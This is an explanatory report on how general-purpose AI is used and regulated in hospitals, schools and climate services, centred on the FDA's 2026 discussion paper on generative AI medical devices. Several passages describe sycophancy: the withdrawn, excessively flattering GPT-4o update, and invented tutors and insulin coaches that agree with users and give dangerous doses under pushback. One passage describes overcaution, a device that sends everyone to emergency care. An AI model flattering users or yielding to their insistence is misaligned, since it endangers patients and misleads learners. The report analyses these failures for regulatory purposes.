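# Regulating general-purpose AI in healthcare, education and climate work

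## How AI is used in hospitals, schools and climate work, and who regulates it

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most are large language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of writing. Some authors call general-purpose models foundation models, and the most capable ones at a given time are called frontier models. These models are awkward to regulate because the same one can explain a blood test to a patient, help a pupil with fractions and translate a storm warning. Medicine, schooling, weather warnings and electricity each have their own authorities and laws, and legislators wrote most of those laws for products and people with one recognisable job.

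### Patients and doctors

A poll of 2,480 people by KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults were using AI tools or chatbots for health information at least once a month in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. The Pew Research Center's figure for June 2026 is higher, at 34%, because *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) counted anyone who ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of adults used one to work out what was causing their symptoms, a fifth to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

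That 15% should probably interest regulators most, since some of them will never reach a professional who could catch a mistake. The US broadcaster PBS reports a Gallup study in which a small but notable share of respondents said they had used AI because health care was too expensive or inconvenient. Nearly all the health users in the Pew survey called the information at least somewhat helpful, but that measures satisfaction rather than accuracy. In KFF's poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false.

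The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up steeply from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association also lengthened its list of applications from 15 to 17, which may account for a little of the rise. The survey's executive summary says that over 80% of physicians currently use AI at work, but the widely cited figure of 81% overstates use because it includes the 9% who did not know which applications their practice offered.

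Doctors mostly use AI for paperwork and reading. In the same survey, 39% used it to summarise medical research and standards of care, 30% to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, and 28% to summarise patients' charts. Only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. The association did not separate general-purpose models from other kinds, but language models are good at summarising and drafting, so they very likely account for most of that use.

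### Pupils and teachers

Seven in ten US teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,017 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2026. eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026) cites survey data from the research organisation RAND, in which the share of students using AI for homework, including college students, rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* puts use among high school students at up to 84% by the middle of 2025. Differences in age range and question wording must explain much of the gap between the 48% and 84% figures, which cover roughly the same months, so the rise in use is clearer than the share of students using AI.

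Among the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 25% sometimes hand in its answers unchanged, 45% use it to brainstorm, and 43% use it to check finished work (respondents could choose more than one use).

Teachers' use of AI has levelled off. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), an October report for the polling company Gallup, found that 59% of educators in US schools had used AI tools the previous year, and 64% of those users said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. A month later, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) found that educators' use had been steady over the past year.

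### Weather services and power companies

Climate work here means weather forecasting, public warnings and running electricity grids. Adoption is harder to measure in this field because it has few organisations and the large polls of 2026 cover patients, doctors, pupils and teachers. General-purpose models are used in climate work, mostly for tasks that support the technical work. In late 2023, for example, the US National Weather Service began using software from Lilt, a company that adapts large language models to weather vocabulary, to translate forecasts and warnings produced by other means into Spanish and other languages.

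Forecasting models are usually specialised, meaning they can do only one task. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running an AI model called AIFS alongside its conventional system in February 2025. AIFS was trained on decades of weather records. It takes in the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next six hours, repeating the process to forecast many days ahead. It cannot answer users' questions. Grid operators also tend to use specialised models to predict demand or the output of wind farms.

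Medicine also uses many specialised AI systems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has authorised well over a thousand devices that contain AI, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a guide by practising lawyers. Most of these process or interpret medical images. Health chatbots and AI tutors, by contrast, are mostly general-purpose models with added instructions and a new interface.

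The difference matters for regulation because a specialised model can be tested against known outcomes. A forecaster can compare yesterday's prediction with today's weather, and a hospital can compare an image-reading model's findings with biopsy results. No single test of this kind covers a chatbot that answers any question. The chatbot also has no fixed intended use. This is the purpose the maker states for a product, and it often decides whether a sector's rules apply. Medical device law covers software sold to detect strokes, but it is much less clear whether the law covers a chatbot offered for everything when users describe their headaches to it.

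### From developer to classroom

The AI tutor Khanmigo shows how a general-purpose model reaches its users. OpenAI, the developer, trained the underlying model, GPT-4. Khan Academy, a US nonprofit that publishes free lessons, launched Khanmigo in March 2023. It is the supplier, the organisation that builds a product on the model. A school district that gives Khanmigo to its pupils is the deployer. Newark, New Jersey, was one of the first districts to try it.

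OpenAI, Khan Academy and the school district each control a different part of how Khanmigo works in class. OpenAI decides what the model is trained on, which requests it refuses and when a new version replaces an old one. Khan Academy writes the standing instructions that tell the model to guide pupils through maths problems with questions and hints instead of giving them the answer. It also adds filters and lets teachers read the conversations. The district decides which classes get the tutor and how closely adults supervise its use. If Khanmigo accepts a wrong answer as correct, the fault could lie with the model, the instructions or the supervision, and the teacher can't easily tell which.

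Many suppliers build on the same developer's models, so one change by the developer can affect many products. If OpenAI made a model more likely to agree with users, a tutor built on it might start to praise bad reasoning, and an unrelated company's health chatbot might start to confirm patients' self-diagnoses, even though neither supplier had changed its own product. Something similar happened in ChatGPT in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model, found that it had become excessively flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Suppliers can partly protect themselves by staying on a fixed version of a model, which developers often allow. But developers also retire old versions, and suppliers then have to switch to another version and test everything again.

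The chain is often shorter than this. When a patient uses ChatGPT at home, OpenAI is both developer and supplier, and no hospital acts as deployer. Most people who use AI for health use it this way. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports a December 2025 survey in which nearly three-quarters of those who had used chatbots for health information used ChatGPT, while 5% used a chatbot from a healthcare provider and 4% used one from an insurer. Rock Health is a venture fund with a financial interest in digital health, but Common Sense Media's survey found a similar pattern among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork. Of these, 68% use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo.

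Any rule that works through hospitals and schools therefore has limited reach. Common Sense Media also found that 44% of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had encountered a block on a school network or device. Of those, 59% had switched to a personal device to get around it, or about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork.

### Where a rule can act

A government that wants to make these products safer can step in at several points along the chain.

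Regulation can place duties on the developer, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. These duties cover every product built on the model, including ChatGPT on a patient's phone. But a developer cannot foresee every use, and a model that is harmless when helping someone write poetry may be dangerous when giving advice about medicines.

In premarket review, an authority checks the finished product before anyone may sell or use it. The reviewer can focus on one purpose and ask for evidence about it. This works best when the product doesn't change after the review, but a product built on someone else's model may change when that model does. Some regulators have added a less strict version called a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the regulator suspends certain rules for a limited time in return for data and safeguards.

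Rules can also bind the professional or the institution. Chambers' contributors, writing from very different legal systems, describe much the same principle, that the human professional keeps ultimate responsibility for the patient's care. This is appealing because licensing and discipline for doctors already exist, but it is less certain that a doctor can carry that responsibility. A summary of a long chart saves time only if the doctor does not then read the whole chart, and a doctor who has not read it is poorly placed to notice what the summary left out. Schools have often given their staff little guidance. When Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026, 34% had no guidance from administrators on how to use AI for their tasks and 48% had only informal guidance, which leaves 18% with a written policy or something like it.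 In Common Sense Media's survey, 35% of teenagers did not know or did not understand their school's rules.

Post-market monitoring means checking how a product performs once people are using it. It can catch changes to the underlying model after any review, and Chambers describes the FDA as relying on it more heavily while narrowing its oversight of lower-risk digital health tools. But monitoring depends on somebody noticing the harm and connecting it to the product, and a doctor will not report a chatbot without knowing that it advised the patient. In the American Medical Association's survey, 30% of physicians thought that most of their patients were probably using AI, yet 29% had never had a patient mention it.

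The last point is compensation through the courts. The threat of a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour without any regulator understanding the product first, but courts award compensation only after the harm is done, and a claimant has to show which link in the chain caused the injury. A new EU Product Liability Directive, which member states have until December 2026 to adopt, is meant to make that easier. It extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to software and AI systems and lightens the burden of proof for people harmed by opaque technology.

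The American Medical Association asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Physicians, who can themselves be sued by patients, ranked clear liability frameworks first and post-market surveillance second, ahead of more oversight of AI medical devices by bodies such as the FDA.

### Who holds which power

The power to regulate the model itself, where it exists, belongs to a general AI authority, such as the European Commission in the EU, rather than to a regulator in any of the four fields. The other powers belong to quite different bodies depending on the sector.

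| Point of action | Health | Education | Weather services | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product before sale | Medical device regulator | Usually no approval; ministry standards and school purchasing rules | Usually no approval; the weather service runs its own tests | Usually no approval of software; the grid operator runs its own tests |
| Professional or institution | Licensing boards, hospital inspectors | Ministries, US states and districts, school inspectors | The government department above the service | Energy regulators |
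| Monitoring in use | Medical device regulator | School inspectors, data protection authorities | The weather service, by checking forecasts against the weather | Energy regulators and reliability bodies |
| Compensation | Courts | Courts | Courts, subject to the state's immunity | Courts, subject to limits in utilities' terms of service |

Health is the only one of these fields with a strong regulator. In the US, the FDA can keep a medical device off the market, and state boards license the doctors who use it. Neither may oversee a product that isn't a medical device, because the boards license doctors rather than products.

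Many authorities oversee schools, but few of them inspect products. Federal law bars the US Department of Education from directing what schools teach, so states and thousands of districts make their own decisions about AI, and each district buys its own tools. Stanford SCALE says schools are buying AI tools very quickly, often with little independent evidence about their effect on long-term learning. England is more centralised, and its education ministry can set expectations for every state school.

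A national weather service is unusual because the state both deploys the AI and largely checks its own work. The World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, sets common technical standards but cannot punish a country for a bad forecast. The public cannot easily sue either. In 1986 a US appeals court overturned an award to the families of fishermen who died in a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to predict, because the law protects the government's discretionary decisions about how it runs its forecasting.

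Electricity regulators have strong enforcement powers, but they use them to protect reliability and control prices. In the US, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes mandatory reliability standards for the companies that run the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the standards. Either can penalise a company that breaks them. State commissions oversee local utilities and what they charge. If an operator's AI tool helps cause a blackout, these bodies will ask whether the operator met its duties, but they may never contact the tool's supplier.

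### Sector rules and cross-sector laws

Nearly all the powers in the table come from sector rules, which apply to one field whatever technology people use in it. A cross-sector law governs AI in many fields. The main example is the EU AI Act, though the EU has postponed its heaviest duties. South Korea has also had a cross-sector law since January 2026. It requires transparency, impact assessment and human oversight where "high-impact" AI is used in healthcare. The US federal government relies mainly on sector agencies, though some states have passed AI laws.

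The case for sector rules is that a regulator's staff understand the harms in their field, such as patient injuries or blackouts, and can judge whether an error matters. But a fault in a general-purpose model can affect clinics and classrooms at the same time, and each regulator will see only the part in its own sector, if it has jurisdiction at all. A cross-sector law can reach the developer and cover uses that no sector regulator claims. But lawmakers have to write duties that make sense for both an AI tutor and an AI grid controller, and someone then has to work out the technical details for each field. Sector and cross-sector rules also overlap. An AI medical device in the EU comes under both the AI Act and the medical device regulations, and Chambers notes a proposal that could leave the device regulations as the main regime.

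Both approaches face the pacing problem, which is that technology tends to change faster than the rules that govern it. Developers release new models several times a year, while a major law can take several years to draft, pass and bring into force.

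## How the FDA may test generative AI medical devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on how the agency might test medical devices that run on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. The paper sets no requirements for companies that apply now, and the agency describes it as neither draft nor final guidance.

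### Why device review fits generative AI badly

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices so far are in Class II, for moderate risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Their suppliers usually file a 510(k) notification, which compares the new device with a similar one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and a Class III device needs full premarket approval with clinical evidence. On every route, the FDA judges the device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Later changes often need another submission.

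Testing on labelled data works well for software that looks for an irregular heartbeat in a 30-second recording. The supplier collects several thousand recordings that cardiologists have labelled, runs the software on them, and counts the missed cases and false alarms. The software gives the same result for the same recording every time, so the figures will still hold later.

A chatbot that discusses chest pain is much harder to test. Patients can describe their pain in any words and order. Even if only twenty yes-or-no facts mattered, they would have more than a million combinations, without counting differences in wording. The chatbot may also answer the same description differently on different days. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's guide to the paper, lists several parts that can change after sale, including the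 underlying model, the standing instructions, the safety filters and how the product looks up information. A supplier that builds on another company's model may not know how that company trained or tested it.

Aldo Badano, who directs a software laboratory at the FDA, had already told the agency's advisory committee that open-ended inputs and outputs make it hard even to define a product's intended use, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

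The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that none of the AI devices the agency has authorised so far uses generative AI. In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review, counts one such device, a product from the company UpDoc that the agency cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes the UpDoc product as holding a conversation with the patient while a fixed protocol makes the decisions.

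### A grid for risk

The FDA's first proposal is a grid with two axes. One axis measures how independently a product acts. The least independent products only give information, such as a heart disease risk score. Products at the next level direct somebody to act, for example by telling a patient to seek emergency care. Above them are products that act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent products act alone. The other axis measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause, from limited to severe. Suppliers would need more evidence for products that are high on both axes.

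The three products below are invented, but their tasks come from examples that Innolitics reports from the FDA's paper. In this scenario, a different supplier built each product on the same general-purpose model.

| Product | How independently it acts | Harm from a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| A rash app that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs the patient | Usually limited |
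| An insulin coach that tells patients how to adjust their long-acting insulin | Directs the patient | Severe, because too much insulin can cause a coma |
| A stroke system that orders clot-dissolving drugs without a doctor's approval | Acts alone | Severe, because the drugs can cause fatal bleeding |

A supplier could not lower its product's position just by rewording its outputs. Hall Render notes that an output can direct a patient without using words such as "should" or "recommend", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. The FDA would also look at whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions.

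*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA has not linked positions on the grid to the three device classes or to particular amounts of evidence.

The agency invited comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and developers of general-purpose models, supported the two axes in principle. But it warned that two reviewers could place the same device differently, because the FDA gives no objective criteria for distinguishing information from direction. It also feared that requirements that change sharply at a boundary would encourage companies to design around it instead of reducing risk.

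The Chamber also objected to treating products for patients as riskier by default, which the FDA is considering because patients may be less able to spot a bad answer. The Chamber would judge risk by whether anything comes between the output and a medical decision. An app that prepares questions for a patient's next appointment is quite different from one that changes a dose today. That is a fair point, but the insulin coach would still count as riskier, because nobody checks its advice before the patient injects.

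### Examining a device as medicine examines a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to testing devices, similar to how doctors are assessed. Examiners test a sample of a trainee doctor's knowledge and skills rather than every case the doctor might meet, and then experienced doctors watch the trainee at work. For a device, the exam would be benchmarking, in which the supplier runs it through a large set of prepared cases without involving patients. The device would then undergo clinical confirmation under real or realistic conditions.

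The supplier would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, filters and interface, because the underlying model's test scores are not enough. Two products built on the same model could get quite different results.

Innolitics lists ten elements that the benchmarks might cover, depending on the product:

- Three concern safety. The device should recognise an emergency, stay within its task when a user tries to trick or pressure it, and show uncertainty where the evidence is uncertain.
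- Four concern clinical skill: medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation and communication. A calculation test might give a child's weight in pounds and check whether the device converts it to kilograms before working out a dose.
- Two concern consistency. Testers would repeat and reword questions, and compare results across dialects, levels of literacy and demographic groups.
- One applies only to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

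Too much caution would also count against a device. A device that sent everyone to the emergency department would fail, even though it would never miss a heart attack.

The supplier would set the scoring rules and pass marks in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the supplier and the model's developer. The FDA may allow a language model to act as a grader if it is equally independent. Innolitics welcomes this because clinicians could grade 1,000 reports by hand and a model could learn from those grades to assess the other 9,000. That would save a lot of money, though a grader built on a similar model might miss the same kinds of errors that the device makes.

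The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions during training. When every leading model scores near the top, the test no longer shows which ones are better. Exam questions are also usually tidier than what patients say.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it thinks the word suggests a general, human-like ability, and it asked for tests of specific tasks instead. The FDA already plans to fit the tests to each device's intended use, so the two approaches seem to differ little in practice. But the public could easily assume that a device that passes a doctor-style exam is as good as a doctor.

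Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, raises a more basic problem in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Pass marks normally come from the supplier's design requirements, which set out what the product must do, but Lenz objects that the FDA has not explained how to write such requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Arguably, the agency should have started there. For questions with no single right answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician. The median clinician makes mistakes too, so the second option would mean deciding how many of those mistakes the device may make.

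### What only a clinic can show

The FDA describes five methods of clinical confirmation, which Innolitics puts in order of rising rigour and exposure of patients. For the insulin coach, they might work like this:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the supplier gives the coach messages and glucose readings from past patients and checks its advice.
2. In shadow deployment, the coach runs alongside a working clinic, but its advice stays hidden and affects nobody's care.
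3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the coach.
4. Clinicians judge its advice in real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a person or the device gave it.
5. In a prospective study, researchers enrol patients, let them use the coach and follow what happens. This may be a randomised trial.

The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device, and it has asked for advice on how large the studies should be. The first two methods are cheap and safe because nobody acts on the output, but for the same reason they can't show whether a patient would misread the advice or a busy nurse would ignore it.

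A study in Kenya shows how much this matters. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool called AI Consult. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to read clinicians' notes during a visit and respond with a colour. Green meant no concerns, and yellow meant advice the clinician could choose to read. Red meant a possible safety problem, and the clinician had to look at the warning before continuing.

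*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits by clinicians who had the AI Consult tool with visits by clinicians who did not, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians then looked for errors in the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They avoided about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

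The tool did not have this effect at first. Clinicians left a red warning unresolved in roughly 35% to 40% of visits, whether or not they could see the warnings. Penda then had colleagues coach the clinicians on using the tool, and tracked how they responded to it. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. A benchmark of the model would not have shown this improvement, because the coaching changed the clinicians' behaviour rather than the model's medical knowledge.

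The results call for some caution. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been better note-taking. Among patients who answered a follow-up, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which has an interest in a good result. A US doctor with more training and more time per patient might gain less from the tool. Still, the study measured clinicians working with real patients, which tests on prepared cases cannot do.

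### Less proof before sale, more checking afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the supplier monitors it closely afterwards. The supplier could periodically rerun the original benchmarks, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, meaning a gradual change in performance. AI agents might do some of this monitoring, but they would need to be tested too.

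Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before sale for monitoring afterwards. A study before sale examines one version of a product, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring continues as the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells help with FDA submissions to companies that would save money under such a rule, but it is right that monitoring can cover later versions that a study before sale would miss.

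Monitoring finds an error only after the device has reached patients, and rare errors take a long time to appear. Suppose clinicians review 200 uses of a product each week. If the rash app gives bad advice in one conversation out of 50, they will see about four bad answers in the first week, on average. If the stroke system makes a fatal mistake once in 2,000 uses, they will wait an average of ten weeks to see one, and patients outside the sample may die in the meantime. Relying on monitoring therefore makes most sense where a wrong output does limited harm.

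Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was glad the FDA was focusing on monitoring, because current standards are looser than they should be. She thinks suppliers should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

Lenz doubts that the FDA will accept the trade in practice. Earlier guidance already allowed the agency to settle some remaining questions about a device's effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. A pilot called TEMPO may show whether this is changing. It exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent.

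### Confidential files on the underlying models

A supplier often cannot answer the FDA's questions about a model that another company trained. The FDA suggests a master file, a confidential set of documents that the model's developer sends straight to the agency. With the developer's permission, suppliers could refer to the file in their own applications without seeing its contents. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that this resembles how drug regulators handle gel capsules. The capsule maker can keep its recipe from the drug company, but the FDA still needs to know what is in the capsule.

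According to Hall Render, a file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks and for different patient groups, and the developer's commitments about updates. If ten suppliers used the same model, the developer would provide this information only once. The file would not amount to approval of the model for any medical use, and each supplier would still have to show that its own product was safe.

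Filing would be voluntary, which is a weakness because the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks competition could help, because suppliers might prefer a model that makes FDA review easier. This seems plausible for a developer that wants medical customers, but those customers may be a small part of its business, and keeping training data secret is valuable in every other market.

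### Products that take several steps

The paper has separate questions about agents, which can plan a task, use other software and carry out a series of actions. Many agents, such as those that coordinate appointments, may not be medical devices. An agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action could be one, and the FDA is asking whether such agents should face extra tests.

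An agent's early mistake can affect every later step. If the stroke system reads the wrong patient's scan, it may calculate the dose correctly but order the drug for someone who should not have it. The proposed benchmark therefore tests whether an agent detects that one of its tools has failed, and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA has not proposed separate rules for agents.

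### Approving updates in advance

The FDA already has one way to let a device change without a new application each time. In a predetermined change control plan, the supplier describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the supplier can later make those changes, provided it follows the plan.

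This suits the heartbeat software well, because the supplier knows what it will change and decides when. It might plan to retrain the software once a year on new recordings, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cases than the old one.

It has neither advantage when another company updates the underlying model. That company may change thousands of behaviours at once and describe the changes in a few paragraphs. Hall Render sees a tension because these plans cover changes the supplier can define beforehand, and changes to generative AI are hard to define fully.

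A supplier could avoid part of the problem with a plan that specifies the tests an updated product must pass instead of the change itself. The supplier could then replace a model with a later version if the whole product passed the original benchmarks again. Innolitics compares such plans to the programming practice of writing tests before code, except that the FDA approves the tests.

Under such a plan, the supplier would need the developer to warn it of updates and let it keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Contracts can secure both, at least for a while. Without such contracts, the supplier could rerun its tests every night to detect unannounced changes, as Innolitics has proposed, but patients might use a changed product for most of a day before anybody noticed.

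The tests also have to cover whatever changed. If the new model starts giving unprompted advice about medicines that never appeared in the old model's answers, the old benchmark may have no questions on them. So a change control plan could probably cover a scheduled model replacement in a product with a narrow task. It cannot prevent an unannounced change, and it gives little assurance about a product that answers any medical question. It is still unclear whether the FDA would authorise a plan this broad.

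### One update, three products

Suppose the developer of the model behind the three invented products announces that it will retire the current version in six months. The replacement scores higher on medical exams but is more likely to agree with users. The FDA has not decided what each supplier would then have to do. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes possible requirements ranging from a note in the supplier's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The three routes here are one plausible reading.

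The supplier of the rash app reruns its benchmark and finds that the new version tends to agree with users who insist they have poison ivy, even if they also mention swollen lips, which can signal a dangerous allergic reaction. The supplier adds an instruction to ask about swelling and breathing before suggesting any cream. It tests the app again, records the change and switches to the new version. The FDA would see the record only if it inspected the company.

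The insulin coach's change control plan requires 2,000 test conversations and allows no more than four dangerous doses. The old version gave three, but the new one gives nine, mostly when patients insist that a low glucose reading came from a faulty sensor, so the plan doesn't allow the switch. The new version's better exam scores don't help, because it can identify the right dose but still gives a dangerous one when patients push back. The supplier rewrites the instructions and tests again with new conversations, to avoid tuning the product to the old ones. The revised version gives two dangerous doses, and after two weeks of shadow deployment the supplier switches to it without a new application.

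The stroke system acts without a doctor's approval, and its mistakes can kill patients, so its supplier would probably need the FDA's permission first. Testing shows that the new version sometimes orders the drug without checking whether the patient takes blood thinners. The supplier adds a step in which a doctor must approve the order. This makes the system safer and moves it down the grid, but it changes what the FDA authorised. The FDA aims to decide on an ordinary 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time the company spends answering questions, and a high-risk device may take longer. Hospitals lose the system if the old version becomes unavailable before the FDA decides.

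For the stroke system, the date the developer retires its model matters as much as the quality of the tests. The FDA's proposals put duties on the supplier, so a developer would promise longer notice of a retirement only in a contract or a voluntary master file.

### Who answers for errors, and whether the law allows it

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. They argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is convincing for faults inside the product, since a doctor cannot inspect a model's training data or run thousands of test conversations.

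The argument is less convincing for faults in how people use the product. Penda's clinicians began to resolve more warnings after Penda coached them, and a distant supplier would have struggled to provide that coaching. Owens similarly gives suppliers the job of keeping products reliable, and hospitals the job of vetting them and using them responsibly. The FDA has asked how to divide monitoring among suppliers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies. Even if its answer settles who must check the device, liability law would still determine who pays an injured patient.

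The FDA has deliberately left open whether it has the legal power to carry out all of these proposals. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring may need new authority. Current quality rules require suppliers to retest a device when they change its design, but its performance can drift without a design change.

Some lawyers worry instead about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Testing AI devices with a federal exam modelled on medical licensing comes close to licensing doctors, which is the states' job.

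The FDA may not wait for Congress, judging by its history with change control plans. Covington notes that the agency accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Acting without Congress's authorisation may be riskier now, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. A company that challenged the FDA would have a better chance than in 2020.

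In early November 2026 the FDA was still planning to develop its policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are meanwhile building administrative tools and other products that don't trigger device rules.

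## Health advice from general chatbots

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and wellness apps and ask questions about them. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), OpenAI invited people to use it to understand test results, prepare for appointments and weigh up insurance plans, and described it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

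That phrase matters because the FDA's plans for testing generative AI, including its risk grid, apply only to medical devices, and whether ChatGPT Health is a device depends largely on what OpenAI intends it for.

OpenAI began opening Health in ChatGPT to all adult users in the US on 23 July, after a trial with a limited group. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, up from 230 million in January, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Some only want a recipe, but others are deciding whether to see a doctor. In a KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 41% of adults who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a doctor. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients, people used chatbots to spot signs that they needed medical attention and, in one case,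 to compare three surgical options.

### How a disclaimer can keep a chatbot outside device law

US law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. The definition, reprinted in the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers articles intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease. A flat wooden stick is a device if the maker sells it for holding down patients' tongues, but not if it is for ice lollies.

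This intended-use test lets the FDA leave kitchen scales and notebooks unregulated, and companies can usually tell in advance whether they need the agency's permission. It works well for products with one purpose, because a company can't sell a stroke detector without telling hospitals that it detects strokes. But OpenAI doesn't need to tell anyone that ChatGPT can interpret chest pain, because people already have it on their phones and will ask it anyway.

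A disclaimer alone doesn't settle a product's intended use. Under the FDA's regulation on intended use, the agency can infer a company's intent from its statements, the product's design and how the company distributes it. It can also consider whether the company knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. Since 2021, for devices that the FDA has already authorised or exempted from review, knowing that health professionals use the device in another way isn't enough to show a new intended use. ChatGPT doesn't obviously benefit from that limit.

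The FDA could argue that OpenAI intends ChatGPT to guide medical decisions, because the company worked with more than 260 physicians on matters such as how urgently the model should encourage users to see a clinician. OpenAI could answer that any general assistant has to respond somehow when a user mentions chest pain, and that sending the user to a doctor is not treatment. A court might accept either argument. The FDA can also choose which products to pursue, and a long court fight over a popular free product is unattractive. The disclaimer therefore protects OpenAI partly because of the law and partly because of the agency's discretion.

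### What the FDA took out of review

The day before OpenAI's launch, the FDA issued new versions of two guidance documents, one on general wellness products and one on clinical decision support, which is software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. Guidance isn't binding, but companies can use it to see when the agency doesn't plan to intervene. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also note that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

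Since 2016, US law has excluded software from medical device rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce those rules against low-risk products that link healthy habits to a chronic disease, such as an app that promotes sleep and a balanced diet to help people live well with type 2 diabetes.

The biggest change in the FDA's wellness guidance concerns sensors. In mid-2025 the agency insisted that any product estimating blood pressure was a medical device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that the agency has abandoned that position. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now count as a wellness product if it doesn't pierce the skin, its maker intends it only for wellness, and it meets several other conditions.

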